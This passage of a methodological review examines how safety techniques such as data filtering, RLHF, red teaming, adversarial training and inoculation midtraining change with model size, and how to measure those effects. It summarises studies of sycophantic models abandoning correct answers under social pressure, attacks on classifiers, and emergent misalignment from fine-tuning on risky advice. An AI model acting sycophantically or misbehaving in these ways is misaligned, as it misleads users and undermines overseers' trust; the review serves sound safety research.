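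To turn a loss into a compute-equivalent effect, they plotted the baseline models' loss against training compute on log-log axes and joined the points with straight lines. For a filtered model trained with compute C_f, they read off the compute, C_b, at which the baseline curve reaches the same loss. The compute-equivalent effect is C_b / C_f, and the slowdown is its inverse, C_f / C_b.

At 1.8B parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000 times for token removal and about 30 times for document filtering. Both methods had a greater effect in larger models. Tests of when to start filtering, in models of up to 521M parameters, used the same measure. Waiting until 40% of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective.

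These factors are easier to understand as model sizes. Rathi and Radford trained with a compute-optimal number of tokens, roughly 20 per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size. On medical text, the 1.8B model trained with document filtering was therefore about as good as an unfiltered 330M model, and the one trained with token removal was about as good as an unfiltered 22M model.

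That 22M model would be smaller than the smallest baseline Rathi and Radford describe. From 1.8B down to 61M, compute falls by a factor of only about 890, so the 7,000 figure seems to rely on extending the baseline curve beyond its measured range. Their table of model settings lists a 13M model, which would cover the gap, but they don't say whether it belonged to the baseline series. The figure of 30 for document filtering is well inside the measured range.

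A large slowdown can also come from a moderate difference in loss. If the baseline loss follows a power law, falling in proportion to C^(−α), then

slowdown = (L_f / L_b)^(1/α)

where L_f and L_b are the filtered and unfiltered losses at the same compute. With α = 0.1, a loss 10% higher is a slowdown of 2.6, and a loss twice as high is a slowdown of about 1,000. Small errors in the measured loss or in the slope of the baseline curve can therefore change the slowdown a great deal.

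Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, whose work Rathi and Radford cite for this kind of calculation, avoid this magnification by modelling the ratio of errors directly:

G(F) = E_treatment(F) / E_baseline(F) = γ × F^Δβ

Here E is the error or loss, F is scale, γ sets the initial gap, and Δβ is how much the treatment's effect changes with scale. If Δβ is negative, the treatment's error falls faster than the baseline's as models grow. In the 1B, 8B and 70B example, the ratio of treated to untreated failures is 0.67, 0.63 and 0.60. A fitted line gives Δβ of about −0.025, so the ratio falls by about 5% for every tenfold increase in size, the same trend as the rising share of failures removed. For medical loss under filtering, Δβ is positive. Filtered models improve more slowly than unfiltered ones, so the slowdown grows with scale.

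Rathi and Radford also tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning each model on medical text until its loss matched the baseline's. At 1.8B parameters, this took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, a method for removing knowledge from a trained model. But larger models needed less fine-tuning as a proportion of pretraining compute under every method. Filtering's effect therefore grows with model size when measured by slowdown, but shrinks when measured by the share of pretraining compute needed to undo it.

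The compute measure can also express a technique's unwanted effects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a training method that confines unwanted knowledge to certain parameters, and used it to remove biology knowledge from a 254M model. The method slowed the model's learning of general knowledge by 6%. A developer could compare that slowdown with the slowdown on biology in the same units.

### Floors and ceilings

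Rathi and Radford's evidence for a trend with model size comes from loss, because their smaller models were too weak for multiple-choice tests. In early experiments, the untreated versions of these models did so badly on the questions that their scores could not show whether filtering had worked. At 1.8B, the filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while the untreated model did clearly better. If they had relied on multiple-choice scores at every size, filtering would have seemed to do nothing in small models and then suddenly start working in larger ones.

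This is a floor effect. On a test with four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%, and no filter can push it much lower. Researchers can rescale scores so that guessing counts as zero,

adjusted score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

but this can't recover a signal that the test never picked up.

Measuring the probability that a model gives to the right answer can help, because that probability may change before the model's choice does. The question format still matters. When Held and colleagues had models choose among letters on MMLU, scale explained only 28% of the variation in loss. With the cloze format, scale explained 68%, but the highest accuracy fell from 82.0% to 57.7%. When they showed the labelled options and scored the whole label and answer, scale explained 61% and the highest accuracy was 81.3%.

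Ceilings cause a similar problem for large models. Suppose a tenth of the prompts in the running example have faulty answer keys, so the highest possible score is 90%. At 1B, the technique then gains 20 of the 50 available points, or 40%. At 70B, it gains 8 of 10, or 80%. Without accounting for the ceiling, the share of failures removed appears to rise only from 33% to 40%. Checking a sample of the large models' failures by hand would show whether the test has such a ceiling.

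### Errors from questions and from training runs

A test uses only some of the questions that researchers could have asked, so every score has a sampling error. For a score y on n independent questions,

standard error = √[y × (1 − y) / n]

With 500 prompts, the standard error of the technique effect in the example is 3.1 points at 1B and 2.3 points at 70B, if the errors in each score are independent. The size interaction combines the errors of four scores, so its standard error is √(3.1² + 2.3²) = 3.9 points. The 95% interval for the 12-point fall from 1B to 70B is about −20 to −4. For the 5-point fall from 1B to 8B, the interval is about −13 to +3, so 500 prompts are too few to show that the effect shrank between those sizes.

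Researchers can reduce this error by comparing the models prompt by prompt, since both answer the same ones. Let b be the share of prompts that only the treated model handles safely and c the share that only the untreated model does. The effect is b − c, and

standard error of the effect = √[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n]

If the technique fixes 25% of the prompts at 1B and breaks 5%, comparing results prompt by prompt lowers the standard error from 3.1 to 2.3 points. That comparison requires the result for every prompt, which readers can't recover from two average scores.

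A model's answers can also vary from one attempt to the next. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on mathematics problems, changing only the random seed that controls how a model samples its answers. The standard deviations ranged from 5 to 15 points. Scores varied most on small tests such as AIME 2024, where each of the 30 problems is worth more than 3 points. Averaging over many attempts reduces this error and takes little extra compute.

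Repeating the test on the same trained model doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. *Projected Distillation* (2026), a paper on teaching models to solve hard problems, reports three training runs of one method that differed only in seed and scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on MATH-500. The average is 58%, with a standard error of about 14 points. For that method, the variation between training runs was roughly fifty times the variation between repeated tests of one model.

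Such a large spread may be unusual (the standard deviation in *StepSafe* was only 0.8 points), but a smaller one can still overturn a result. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* initially calculated an error of ±3.4 points from its 1,000 test questions. Repeating the training with new seeds produced about twice as much variation, which showed that the paper had been reporting differences too small for its experiment to detect.

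In the running example, suppose each model's score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error of the size interaction then rises from 3.9 to 7.1 points, and the interval for the 12-point fall runs from −26 to +2. Using more prompts would narrow this interval only a little. Averaging three training runs for each of the four models would narrow it to between −22 and −2.

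Few teams can afford three runs of a 70B model. *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests estimating the noise from the scores of a single run's last several checkpoints. This is much cheaper, but the checkpoints share the same starting parameters and most of the same training, so the spread of their scores may miss differences between separate runs.

To claim that a technique works on models in general, researchers also have to consider variation between models. They can estimate each kind of uncertainty with a bootstrap, which recalculates the effect many times on random samples drawn with replacement from the data. Resampling the questions shows whether the result for these particular models would hold on similar questions, while resampling the matched pairs of models shows whether the average effect would hold for similar models. De Marez and colleagues found that the average effect of instruction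 tuning across 23 matched pairs passed the test on questions but failed the one on models.

Adding prompts can't make up for having too few models. A study with 100,000 prompts and one pair of models at each size can measure the effect in those pairs very precisely, but it provides little evidence about how much the effect would vary in another model family.

### Few sizes and the risk of extrapolation

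Most studies test only a few model sizes, which makes trends hard to establish. A straight line fitted to the effects of 20, 15 and 8 points against the logarithm of model size falls by 6.5 points for every tenfold increase in size, and every effect is within 0.6 points of it. Yet the usual 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from −13.5 to +0.4, which includes the possibility of no change. The interval is this wide because three sizes leave only one degree of freedom for estimating the error, so the standard error is multiplied by 12.7. With five sizes, the multiplier would be 3.2.

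Held and colleagues recommend interpreting Δβ only when its sign is significant at the 5% level in a bootstrap test. They also list the calculation's assumptions, which include a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes, a wide enough range of scales and little variation from other causes. To meet these conditions, they trained 255 models, 85 on each of three datasets, with compute from 10^18 to 10^20 operations.

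Their results show how misleading a single small scale can be. In models trained on one of the datasets, Nigerian and Singaporean English started within a percentage point of each other in performance relative to American English. At 10^20 operations, the models were about 2% worse on Singaporean English than on American English, and about 5% worse on Nigerian English. The gaps between varieties changed when Held and colleagues increased model size with the number of tokens fixed, but stayed almost the same when they trained one small model on more tokens. Researchers therefore can't assume that a trend with parameter count will hold when the extra compute comes from longer training.

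When a model family has too few sizes, researchers can use results from other models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) related the results of about 100 public models to a few general measures of capability. The relationships often followed S-shaped curves, which allow for floors and ceilings better than straight lines do. The paper used them to predict how the benefit of asking a model to reason step by step would change as models improved. But combining families brings back the differences in data and training that matched pairs remove, so such a curve can only supplement the paired results.

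Extending a trend beyond the largest tested model is even riskier. The straight line through the three effects reaches zero at about 1.3 trillion parameters, and beyond that it predicts that the technique does harm. If the technique instead kept removing 40% of failures, it would help at every size. We can't tell from the three measured effects which prediction is right.

For example, the advantage of heavily filtering training data disappeared with scale in two studies. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used an automatic filter to rank a collection of web text, then compared models trained on the best 3%, 10%, 30% or all of it. At small compute budgets, the models trained on the best 3% were the most accurate. As compute increased, models trained with progressively lighter filtering overtook them. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied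 training with a lot of compute and a limited supply of text, and found that with enough compute, unfiltered text worked best.

Those filters were meant to make models more capable, so their results don't contradict Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering medical text has a larger effect on larger models. But Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from material it finds with a search tool. They call for experiments on models larger than 7B.

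## Techniques whose measured gain grew with model size

Several studies have compared treated and untreated models at a range of sizes and measured larger gains in the larger models. Rathi and Radford's study of filtering medical text is one example, and most of the early studies come from Anthropic. The gain can grow because the technique works better on large models, but sometimes it grows because the treatment harms small models, or because untreated large models have a problem that small ones lack, which leaves more to fix.

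### RLHF and the alignment tax

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used RLHF on seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. To test whether training a model to be helpful and harmless would damage its general abilities, they compared each RLHF model with a plain language model of the same size on seven tests of exam knowledge, common sense, trivia and similar skills.

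An alignment tax is a loss of general performance caused by alignment training. In this study, the tax was severe in small models. At 13B and 52B, the RLHF models did better than the plain models when the prompt contained only the question, and about as well when it also contained a few solved examples. On programming tests, RLHF also made small models worse and large models better. On TruthfulQA, RLHF helped the large models, and the gain increased with size.

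A researcher who tested only small models would have concluded that RLHF makes models less capable. Bai and colleagues warn in a footnote that doing alignment research only on small models could mislead anyone who naively extrapolates from the results.

Their results show less clearly whether RLHF itself works better on large models. The large models' advantage on ordinary tests disappeared once the prompt included solved examples, so RLHF may mostly have taught them to handle questions without examples. In programming, a base code model with a suitable prompt did slightly better than the RLHF model. Listing the options in the multiple-choice questions also tended to raise large models' scores and lower small ones', and made some improvements look more sudden than they were.

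Bai and colleagues also asked crowdworkers which model's answers they preferred and converted the choices into Elo scores, a rating scale on which equal gaps mean equal odds of being preferred. They compared RLHF models with context-distilled models, which were fine-tuned to imitate the effect of the 14-conversation prompt. The two groups' scores formed roughly parallel lines when plotted against model size, so the gain from RLHF was about the same at every size on the measure closest to what it was supposed to improve. Because the context-distilled models had already received an alignment technique, this gain is what RLHF adds to the effect of the prompt.

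The plain models used in the ordinary tests were a better control, but the treatment suited some sizes better than others. Almost all the feedback came from conversations with 52B models, so the small models learned from judgements of text unlike their own. The small models were also harder to train stably, and Bai and colleagues dropped the 3B code model for this reason. Some of the alignment tax may therefore come from the feedback data rather than model size. Collecting feedback on each model's own answers would test this.

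### Human red teaming of the same models

Red teaming means trying to make a model behave badly to find its weaknesses. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts on models from the same project with 2.7B, 13B and 52B parameters. The workers did not know which model they were talking to. A preference model, trained to predict which responses people find less harmful, then scored each conversation for harmlessness based on the assistant's worst response.

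| Model type | Treatment | Harmlessness as size grows |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | One example conversation, to make it act as an assistant | Flat |
| Prompted | The 14-conversation prompt or training to imitate it | Flat |
| Rejection sampling | Generates 16 responses and keeps the two with the best harmlessness scores | Flat |
| RLHF | Training to raise the preference model's score | Improves |

Models with rejection sampling were the most resistant to red teaming overall, though often because they gave evasive answers. At 52B, RLHF models matched their harmlessness score. Researchers who tested only 52B models would have found the two techniques about equal and missed that RLHF had caught up as model size increased.

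The growth did not appear in the workers' own ratings of their success, which they gave on a scale from 0 to 4 after each conversation. These ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model, but they are noisy and could hide a real trend. When reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 conversations again, their agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, or 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

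The harmlessness score favours RLHF because the RLHF models had been trained to maximise it. Each model was also trained against a preference model of its own size, so the 52B model learned from a 52B preference model and the 2.7B model from a 2.7B one. Bai and colleagues had found that training against a small preference model eventually gives poor results, as judged by the 52B one. Better rewards may therefore explain part of the improvement with size. Training all three models against the same preference model would separate the effect of the model's size from the effect of the preference model's size.

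The plain model served as a control that was close to untreated, since its single example mainly showed it how to hold a conversation. Askell and colleagues had found on fixed tests that the benefit of the 14-conversation prompt grew with model size. But against human red teamers, the prompted models were no more resistant than the plain ones, and at 52B the plain model had a slightly better harmlessness score. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues suggest that the fixed tests may have been less adversarial than a person in conversation.

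### Instructions to avoid bias

Telling a model to avoid bias seems to help only when the model is large enough. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* at eight sizes, from 810M to 175B parameters. They define moral self-correction as a model's ability to avoid harmful outputs when asked to. They gave each model the same question alone, with an instruction to avoid bias, and with that instruction plus a chance to reason before answering. They concluded that the ability emerges at 22B, but their three tests support this to different degrees.

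The first test, BBQ, asks questions that invite a stereotype. For example, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a taxi, and the question is which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't include the answer, so the correct response is that it can't be determined. The bias score is 1 if every answer follows a negative stereotype, −1 if every answer goes against it, and 0 if the answers lean neither way.

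Without the instruction, the bias score stayed at or near 0 until models reached 22B, then rose to about 0.20 in larger ones. At 175B, the instruction reduced the score by about 43%, and adding the reasoning step brought the reduction to about 84%. Smaller models had almost no measured bias to remove, so BBQ could not show whether they could correct themselves. A model that chose between grandfather and grandson at random would also score 0. This is a floor effect like the one in the filtering experiments, except that here the small models' scores look good.

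As in the earlier sycophancy example, comparing models of different sizes would hide the benefit. If the untreated 175B model scored 0.20, the instruction lowered its score to about 0.11. An untreated 13B model scored about 0, so comparing it with the treated 175B model would make the instruction seem to increase bias.

Winogender, the second test, gives better evidence for a threshold. The model fills in a pronoun in a sentence about someone's occupation, such as a nurse. The score is the correlation between how likely the model is to write "her" and the share of women in that occupation. Without an instruction, the correlation was about 0.6 at every size, so small models had as much room to change as large ones. The instruction lowered it only in models of 22B and above. With the reasoning step, it was close to 0 at 175B, mostly because the model chose "their". Because the untreated score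 was similar at every size, the effect grows with model size in both absolute and percentage terms.

In the third test, a law professor asks whether to admit a student to a class, and the researchers change only the student's race. Below 52B, the models treated Black and white students about equally, with or without the instruction. The untreated 52B model was about 15 points less likely to recommend admitting a Black student than an otherwise identical white one, but with the instruction it was about 5 points more likely.

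| Model and treatment | Untreated gap | Treated gap | Change in gap | Change in distance from equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52B, instruction | −15 | +5 | +20 | −10 |
| 175B, instruction and reasoning | −3 | +7 | +10 | +4 |

At 175B, the intervention left the model further from equal treatment than it was with no instruction. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues take no position on which outcome is better, because that depends on the context and local law. But if the goal is equal treatment, this result can't be described as a gain that grows with size.

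The control is the same model without the instruction, which makes it a good control for measuring the instruction's effect. But every model in the study had already received between 50 and 1,000 steps of RLHF, so the experiment can't show whether a 22B base model would respond to the instruction, or whether the threshold would differ without RLHF. The amount of RLHF clearly mattered in two of the tests. On BBQ, more steps lowered the bias score in all three conditions, most strongly in the 175B model. In the admissions test, the instructed 175B model went from favouring white students by 15 points after 50 steps to favouring Black students by 10 points after 1,000.

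### Later work on the 22B threshold

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, found moral self-correction in much smaller models. They tested seven models, from 355M to 70B parameters, on Winogender and parts of BBQ. Every model of 3.8B or more improved when told to avoid stereotypes, while the 1B model sometimes got worse. The two smallest scored about 0 because they couldn't give an answer in the right format.

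They also changed the BBQ scoring to count a response as correct only if it recognised that the question couldn't be answered. A small model that guesses at random therefore scores low, whereas the earlier bias score would have made it look unbiased. The new scoring leaves small models room to improve and makes self-correction easier to detect.

However, the new threshold of 3.8B coincides with a change of model family. The three models below it were GPT-2 and OLMo models, and those at or above it were Phi-3 and three sizes of Llama 2. The 3.8B Phi-3 beat the 70B Llama 2 on BBQ, both with and without the instruction. Liu and colleagues attribute much of Phi-3's performance to its safety training, and they acknowledge that no open family with the same design and training covered the whole range of sizes. Llama 2 was the only family tested at both small and large sizes whose models could answer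 properly, and all three of its models improved, so it shows no threshold between 7B and 70B. The results show that 22B is not a general minimum, but they can't establish a new one.

A better-matched study would use one model family with several sizes on each side of the supposed threshold. It would also need to define how many rounds of instruction count as one treatment. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when researchers repeat the instruction, performance levels off after an average of six rounds. If large models level off sooner than small ones, testing a single round would exaggerate the large models' advantage, so the study should use the same number of rounds at every size or enough rounds for every model to level off.

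*Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (2025) reports that 7B and 8B models fine-tuned to self-correct did better than smaller ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got every question right in four of five tasks, so those tasks could not show any further gain in a larger model. The models again came from different families.

Researchers also disagree about what the ability is. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues thought that large models are better both at following instructions and at learning concepts such as stereotyping. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues that models are not morally sensitive and can't use outside feedback effectively while correcting themselves. Liu and colleagues found some support for both earlier suggestions. Models of 3.8B and above followed even a general request to avoid stereotypes, but only the 70B model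 gained on every task from reasoning first. When told to be biased, the 7B and 70B Llama 2 models gave more biased answers on every task, which suggests that following instructions accounts for at least part of the effect.

### Adversarial training

The red-teaming study covered only three model sizes, too few to establish a clear trend. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested ten sizes of Pythia, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Most of their tests used classifiers, models trained to sort text into two categories, such as spam and not spam. They measured how often an attack made a model wrongly answer a question it had previously answered correctly. Leaving out questions the model already got wrong keeps a lack of ability from being counted as a lack of robustness.

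Without safety training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, the 6.7B model was easier to attack than one about a fiftieth its size. Size made no clear difference on a task comparing the lengths of two words.

Adversarial training means training a model on examples that an attacker has altered to make it fail. Howe and colleagues did this in rounds of 1,000 examples, adding newly attacked ones as the model changed. After five rounds, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Larger models reached the same level of robustness in fewer rounds, so they learned more from each example.

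Whether the gain from adversarial training grows with model size depends on what researchers hold constant. Larger models gain more from the same number of examples, but smaller models gain more from the same amount of compute, because each round takes more compute on a large model. When larger models were more robust to begin with, adversarial training preserved their advantage but didn't increase it. Howe and colleagues describe models of different sizes as benefiting "proportionally".

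Larger models were better at applying what they had learned when the attack changed slightly, but no size did so reliably when it changed more. In another comparison, the researchers trained on a weak attack and tested on a strong one, and small models gained more. The strong attack's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, while the training did little to protect large models. Whether small or large models gain more can therefore depend on which attacks the researchers use for training and testing.

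A defender also has to consider that attackers can spend more. For a single model size, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute that an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against the compute that the defender has spent on adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the relationship has the form

attack compute = k × (defence compute)^b

where k is a constant and b is the slope of the line. The slope was below 1 at every size they studied. If it were 0.7, for example, doubling the defender's compute would raise the attacker's cost by a factor of only 2^0.7, or about 1.6. An attacker who also doubled their compute would then succeed more often than before.

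The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, defenders could eventually have the advantage on sufficiently large models. Testing only one size would have shown just that attackers gain more when both sides double their compute. But the prediction extrapolates beyond the largest models tested, and it concerns classifiers and one type of defence.

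The control for adversarial training was the same classifier before the first round, which had not been trained on attacked examples but had also received less training overall. A control trained for the same number of rounds on ordinary examples would show how much of the gain came from the attacked examples. Its absence probably matters less here than in other studies, since ordinary training on 20,000 examples had left these classifiers vulnerable.

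Howe and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5 Instruct models kept refusing harmful requests under attack. Robustness increased steadily with size, and they think safety training is the reason. They did not test the base versions on this task, so the effects of safety training and size can't be separated. Even before an attack, the smallest model refused only 55.6% of the requests, while the 14B model refused 98.1%.

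### Instruction tuning and preferred responses

*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, May 2026) does include a base model at every size. It compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 at four sizes, using 5,120 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark that marks one response in each pair as preferred. Li calculated the average log-probability per token that each model gave each response, then counted how often the preferred response scored higher. The bottom three rows of the table are calculated from Li's results.

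| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, agreement | 61.48% | 66.52% | 69.28% | 72.62% |
| Instruct, agreement | 62.50% | 67.15% | 72.32% | 77.05% |
| Technique effect, points | 1.02 | 0.63 | 3.04 | 4.43 |
| Share of disagreements removed | 2.6% | 1.9% | 9.9% | 16.2% |
| Change in log-odds | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The instruct model led at every size, but the two models' 95% intervals overlapped at 0.5B and 1.5B. The overlap doesn't prove that instruction tuning had no effect at those sizes, and a pair-by-pair comparison would be more precise. Still, a researcher who tested only the 1.5B models would probably have concluded that instruction tuning made little difference to this measure, and would have missed an effect seven times as large at 7B.

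Instruction tuning produced larger gains at 3B and 7B than at 0.5B and 1.5B on every measure in the table. It also raised the average margin, which is how much higher the model scored the preferred response, by 0.02 at both 0.5B and 1.5B, by 0.10 at 3B and by 0.15 at 7B. By interpolation, the 3B instruct model did about as well as a 6.5B base model would, while the 1.5B instruct model matched a base model of less than 1.8B.

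The size interaction between 0.5B and 7B is 3.4 points. Treating the errors in the four scores as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 5.9, which is probably too wide because all four models were tested on the same pairs. The growth in the gain is therefore unlikely to come from the benchmark's particular choice of questions. But the interval doesn't measure how much the result would vary if the developer trained the models again, because there is only one model of each kind at each size.

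This test avoids many of the format problems that make base models hard to evaluate, because the models didn't have to write an answer and Li gave both versions the same plain prompt. But a model may give a response a higher probability because its wording is more typical, even if another response would be safer or more useful. Agreement also tended to be high for programming and lower for refusals and other safety questions, so the overall result can't show that instruction tuning has a growing effect on safety.

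The controls are Qwen2.5's released base models, which may already have had some of the treatment, as OLMo 2's may have. Howe and colleagues note that larger models generated much of the Qwen2.5 pretraining data. If larger base models learned more assistant behaviour from this text, the true effect could grow faster with size than it does in Li's figures.

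## Techniques whose gain reversed, shrank or varied with model size

Instruction tuning has made some small models worse and most large ones better at resisting social pressure in tests. Another technique worked well at one model size but not at a smaller or a larger one, possibly because the researchers had adjusted its settings for only one of the three sizes.

### Instruction tuning and factual sycophancy

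Factual sycophancy means giving up a correct answer because someone endorses a false one. In the 2023 study that proposed synthetic data as a remedy for sycophancy, Wei and colleagues found that Flan-PaLM models of every size did this even on questions they otherwise answered almost perfectly.

De Marez and colleagues tested 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. These included 23 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models of the same family and size. Each question had two options, the true answer and a plausible false one. The researchers kept a question only if the model preferred the true answer without pressure and also answered correctly in at least one of 20 free attempts.

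They then added a sentence endorsing the false answer. An expert's endorsement flipped the most answers, 55% averaged over all the models. A user who claimed to be very sure flipped 47%, and one who was very unsure flipped 17%. Control prompts with similar social details but no endorsement, such as a user who says they are a professor, flipped fewer than 1%.

For each question, De Marez and colleagues calculated

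truth margin: S₀ = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer), without pressure

shift: ΔS = S under pressure − S₀

The truth margin is the log-odds of the true answer against the false one, so a margin of 2 means that the model gives the true answer about seven times the probability of the false one. The model flips if its starting margin, S₀, is above zero and pressure shifts it by ΔS, so that S₀ + ΔS is below zero. For example, a shift of −3 takes a model from 2 to −1, so it flips, while a model that started at 4 would end at 1 and keep its answer. Yao and colleagues' comparison of the gap between two answers with the push from a user's claim follows the same rule.

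De Marez and colleagues compared models by their worst-case flip rate, which is the flip rate under the kind of pressure that worked best against each model. Instruction-tuned models had the lower rate in 17 of the 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the other was Qwen3-14B. The advantage of instruction tuning was statistically clear only above 7B, the median size. Below 7B, tuning raised the rate by a median of 42 points where it hurt and lowered it by a median of 9 where it helped.

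7B is only a convenient place to divide the sample. In Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, tuning went from harmful to helpful as model size increased and stayed helpful. In the other four families, it switched between harmful and helpful more than once.

Averaging over all model sizes hides how the effect differs between them. On questions where both models in a pair initially preferred the true answer, instruction tuning lowered the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3%. Resampling the questions gives a 95% interval of 5.2 to 8.9 points for this 7-point fall, but the result is not robust to resampling the model pairs. The 28,704 paired observations came from just 87 questions and 23 model pairs. The 7-point average is therefore a poor guide to what tuning will do to another model, particularly a small one.

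The effect also depended on the kind of pressure. Tuning lowered the flip rate by 9.1 points when the user stated a belief and by 6.3 points when the prompt cited other people or an expert. When the user offered money, the rate fell by only 0.7 points, because tuning prevented 327 of the base models' flips but introduced 301 new ones.

### Why the effect changes direction

Instruction tuning can change both the truth margin and the shift. For the same question and the same pressure,

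S(tuned) − S(base) = [S₀(tuned) − S₀(base)] + [ΔS(tuned) − ΔS(base)]

where S is the margin that remains under pressure. The median difference in truth margin was +10.75, so tuned models started out much more confident in the true answer. The median difference in shift was −2.67, so they also moved further towards the false one.

Part of that larger shift arises because tuned models give more extreme probabilities in general. Their truth margins were spread 3.9 times as widely as those of base models. After De Marez and colleagues divided each model's figures by its own spread, the gain in truth margin was still large, at 1.10 standard deviations. The difference in shift was 0.15 standard deviations in favour of the tuned models, too small to distinguish from zero. On average, tuning protected models by making them more confident in the truth, with no detectable change in how far pressure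 moved them relative to that confidence.

Models of up to 2B parameters didn't follow this pattern. Tuning raised their truth margin only modestly, and pressure shifted the tuned models more than the base models, even after the adjustment for spread. Suppose a small base model has a margin of 2 and pressure shifts it by −1.5, so it keeps its answer. If tuning raises the margin to 3 but changes the shift to −4, the tuned model changes its answer under pressure. In a large model, tuning might raise the margin from 4 to 14 and change the shift from −5 to −8, so that only the base model changes its answer.

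The table shows the median change between the smallest and largest model in a family. Positive numbers mean that the larger model is harder to flip. (The rows don't add up exactly because they are medians.)

| Change from smallest to largest model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Truth margin | +2.88 | +7.68 |
| Shift under pressure | −0.85 | +1.44 |
| Margin remaining under pressure | +2.19 | +9.55 |

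As model size increased, truth margin grew 2.7 times as fast in tuned models as in base models. Pressure also moved the larger tuned models less than smaller ones, but it moved the larger base models slightly more.

De Marez and colleagues then tested whether these differences were enough to explain the reversal. They gave base and tuned models the same average truth margin and the same average shift at each size, simulated the resulting flips, and measured the size interaction again. The interaction's share of the explained variation between models fell by about 80% (95% interval: 55% to 92%). Some drop was likely, since a flip depends only on the margin and the shift, but differences in the averages alone could have accounted for less of the interaction. The calculation doesn't explain why tuning makes small models easier to push.

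Flip rates can also hide progress in the untreated models. When De Marez and colleagues grouped questions by how large a model's truth margin was, base models' flip rates hardly changed with model size in any group. Yet the larger base model kept the higher margin under pressure in 81% of comparisons. A flip rate records only whether the margin falls below zero, so it misses any improvement that doesn't move the margin across zero. A paper that reported only flip rates for its untreated models would suggest that size barely helped them.

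Two alignment goals, good calibration and resistance to social pressure, may also conflict. De Marez and colleagues point out that techniques that improve calibration by reducing a model's overconfidence could shrink the truth margin that protects it from social pressure, without changing its accuracy. They haven't tested this.

These results come from two-option questions with a single message of pressure, so they may not carry over to longer conversations. "Instruction tuning" here means whatever each developer did after pretraining, which may differ between sizes of one family, as the supervised data did in OLMo 2. Some of the apparent effect of size could therefore come from differences in post-training.

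### Inoculation midtraining at three sizes

Training data sometimes teach a model a useful skill and a bad habit together. Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving dangerous medical advice, can also make a model misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers fine-tune the model with an added instruction to behave badly, so that it associates the behaviour with the instruction. They then use the model without the instruction.

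O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to build this association earlier. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a base model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super 120B, to name a "quarantine" mode. They then midtrained the model on about 300 million tokens of invented documents in which AI systems behave badly in this mode and well otherwise, plus 300 million tokens of ordinary pretraining data. Next they trained it on 200,000 ordinary conversations, then fine-tuned it on 18,447 examples of risky financial, medical and sports advice, with a system prompt (a standing instruction before the conversation) that placed it in the quarantine mode. They tested the resulting model without the token.

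The study has several controls, which rule out different explanations:

| Comparison model | Midtraining | System prompt during risky-advice training |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | None | None |
| Same prompt | None | Names the quarantine mode, in ordinary tokens |
| Inoculation prompting | None | Tells the model to give harmful advice |
| Harmless documents | Documents in which the mode causes harmless behaviour or no change | Names the quarantine mode |

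At 120B, the model midtrained on a mixture of unsafe behaviours gave risky advice in 21% of tests, compared with 49% for the same-prompt model. On six broader misalignment tests, the averages were 17% and 41%. The system prompt alone therefore can't explain the improvement.

The models trained on harmless documents are the closest to a control, because they had the same amount of midtraining as those trained on unsafe documents. In one set of harmless documents, for example, the quarantine mode makes an AI system relate every question to baking. On average, these models gave risky advice 9.3 points less often than the baseline and scored 13.3 points lower on the broader misalignment tests. With unsafe documents, the reductions were 31.5 and 20.3 points. If both comparisons use the same baseline, the reduction with harmless documents was about 30% as large for risky advice and about two thirds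 as large for broader misalignment. The study has no model that received the same amount of midtraining on ordinary text without the special token, so it can't separate the effect of introducing a special mode from that of extra training.

O'Brien and colleagues report that the technique was ineffective on the 30B model and effective on the 120B model. At 550B, it clearly reduced broader misalignment but made no notable difference to risky advice. The harmless documents also worked about as well as the unsafe ones at 550B, so the documents' content seemed to matter little at that size, though it had mattered at 120B.

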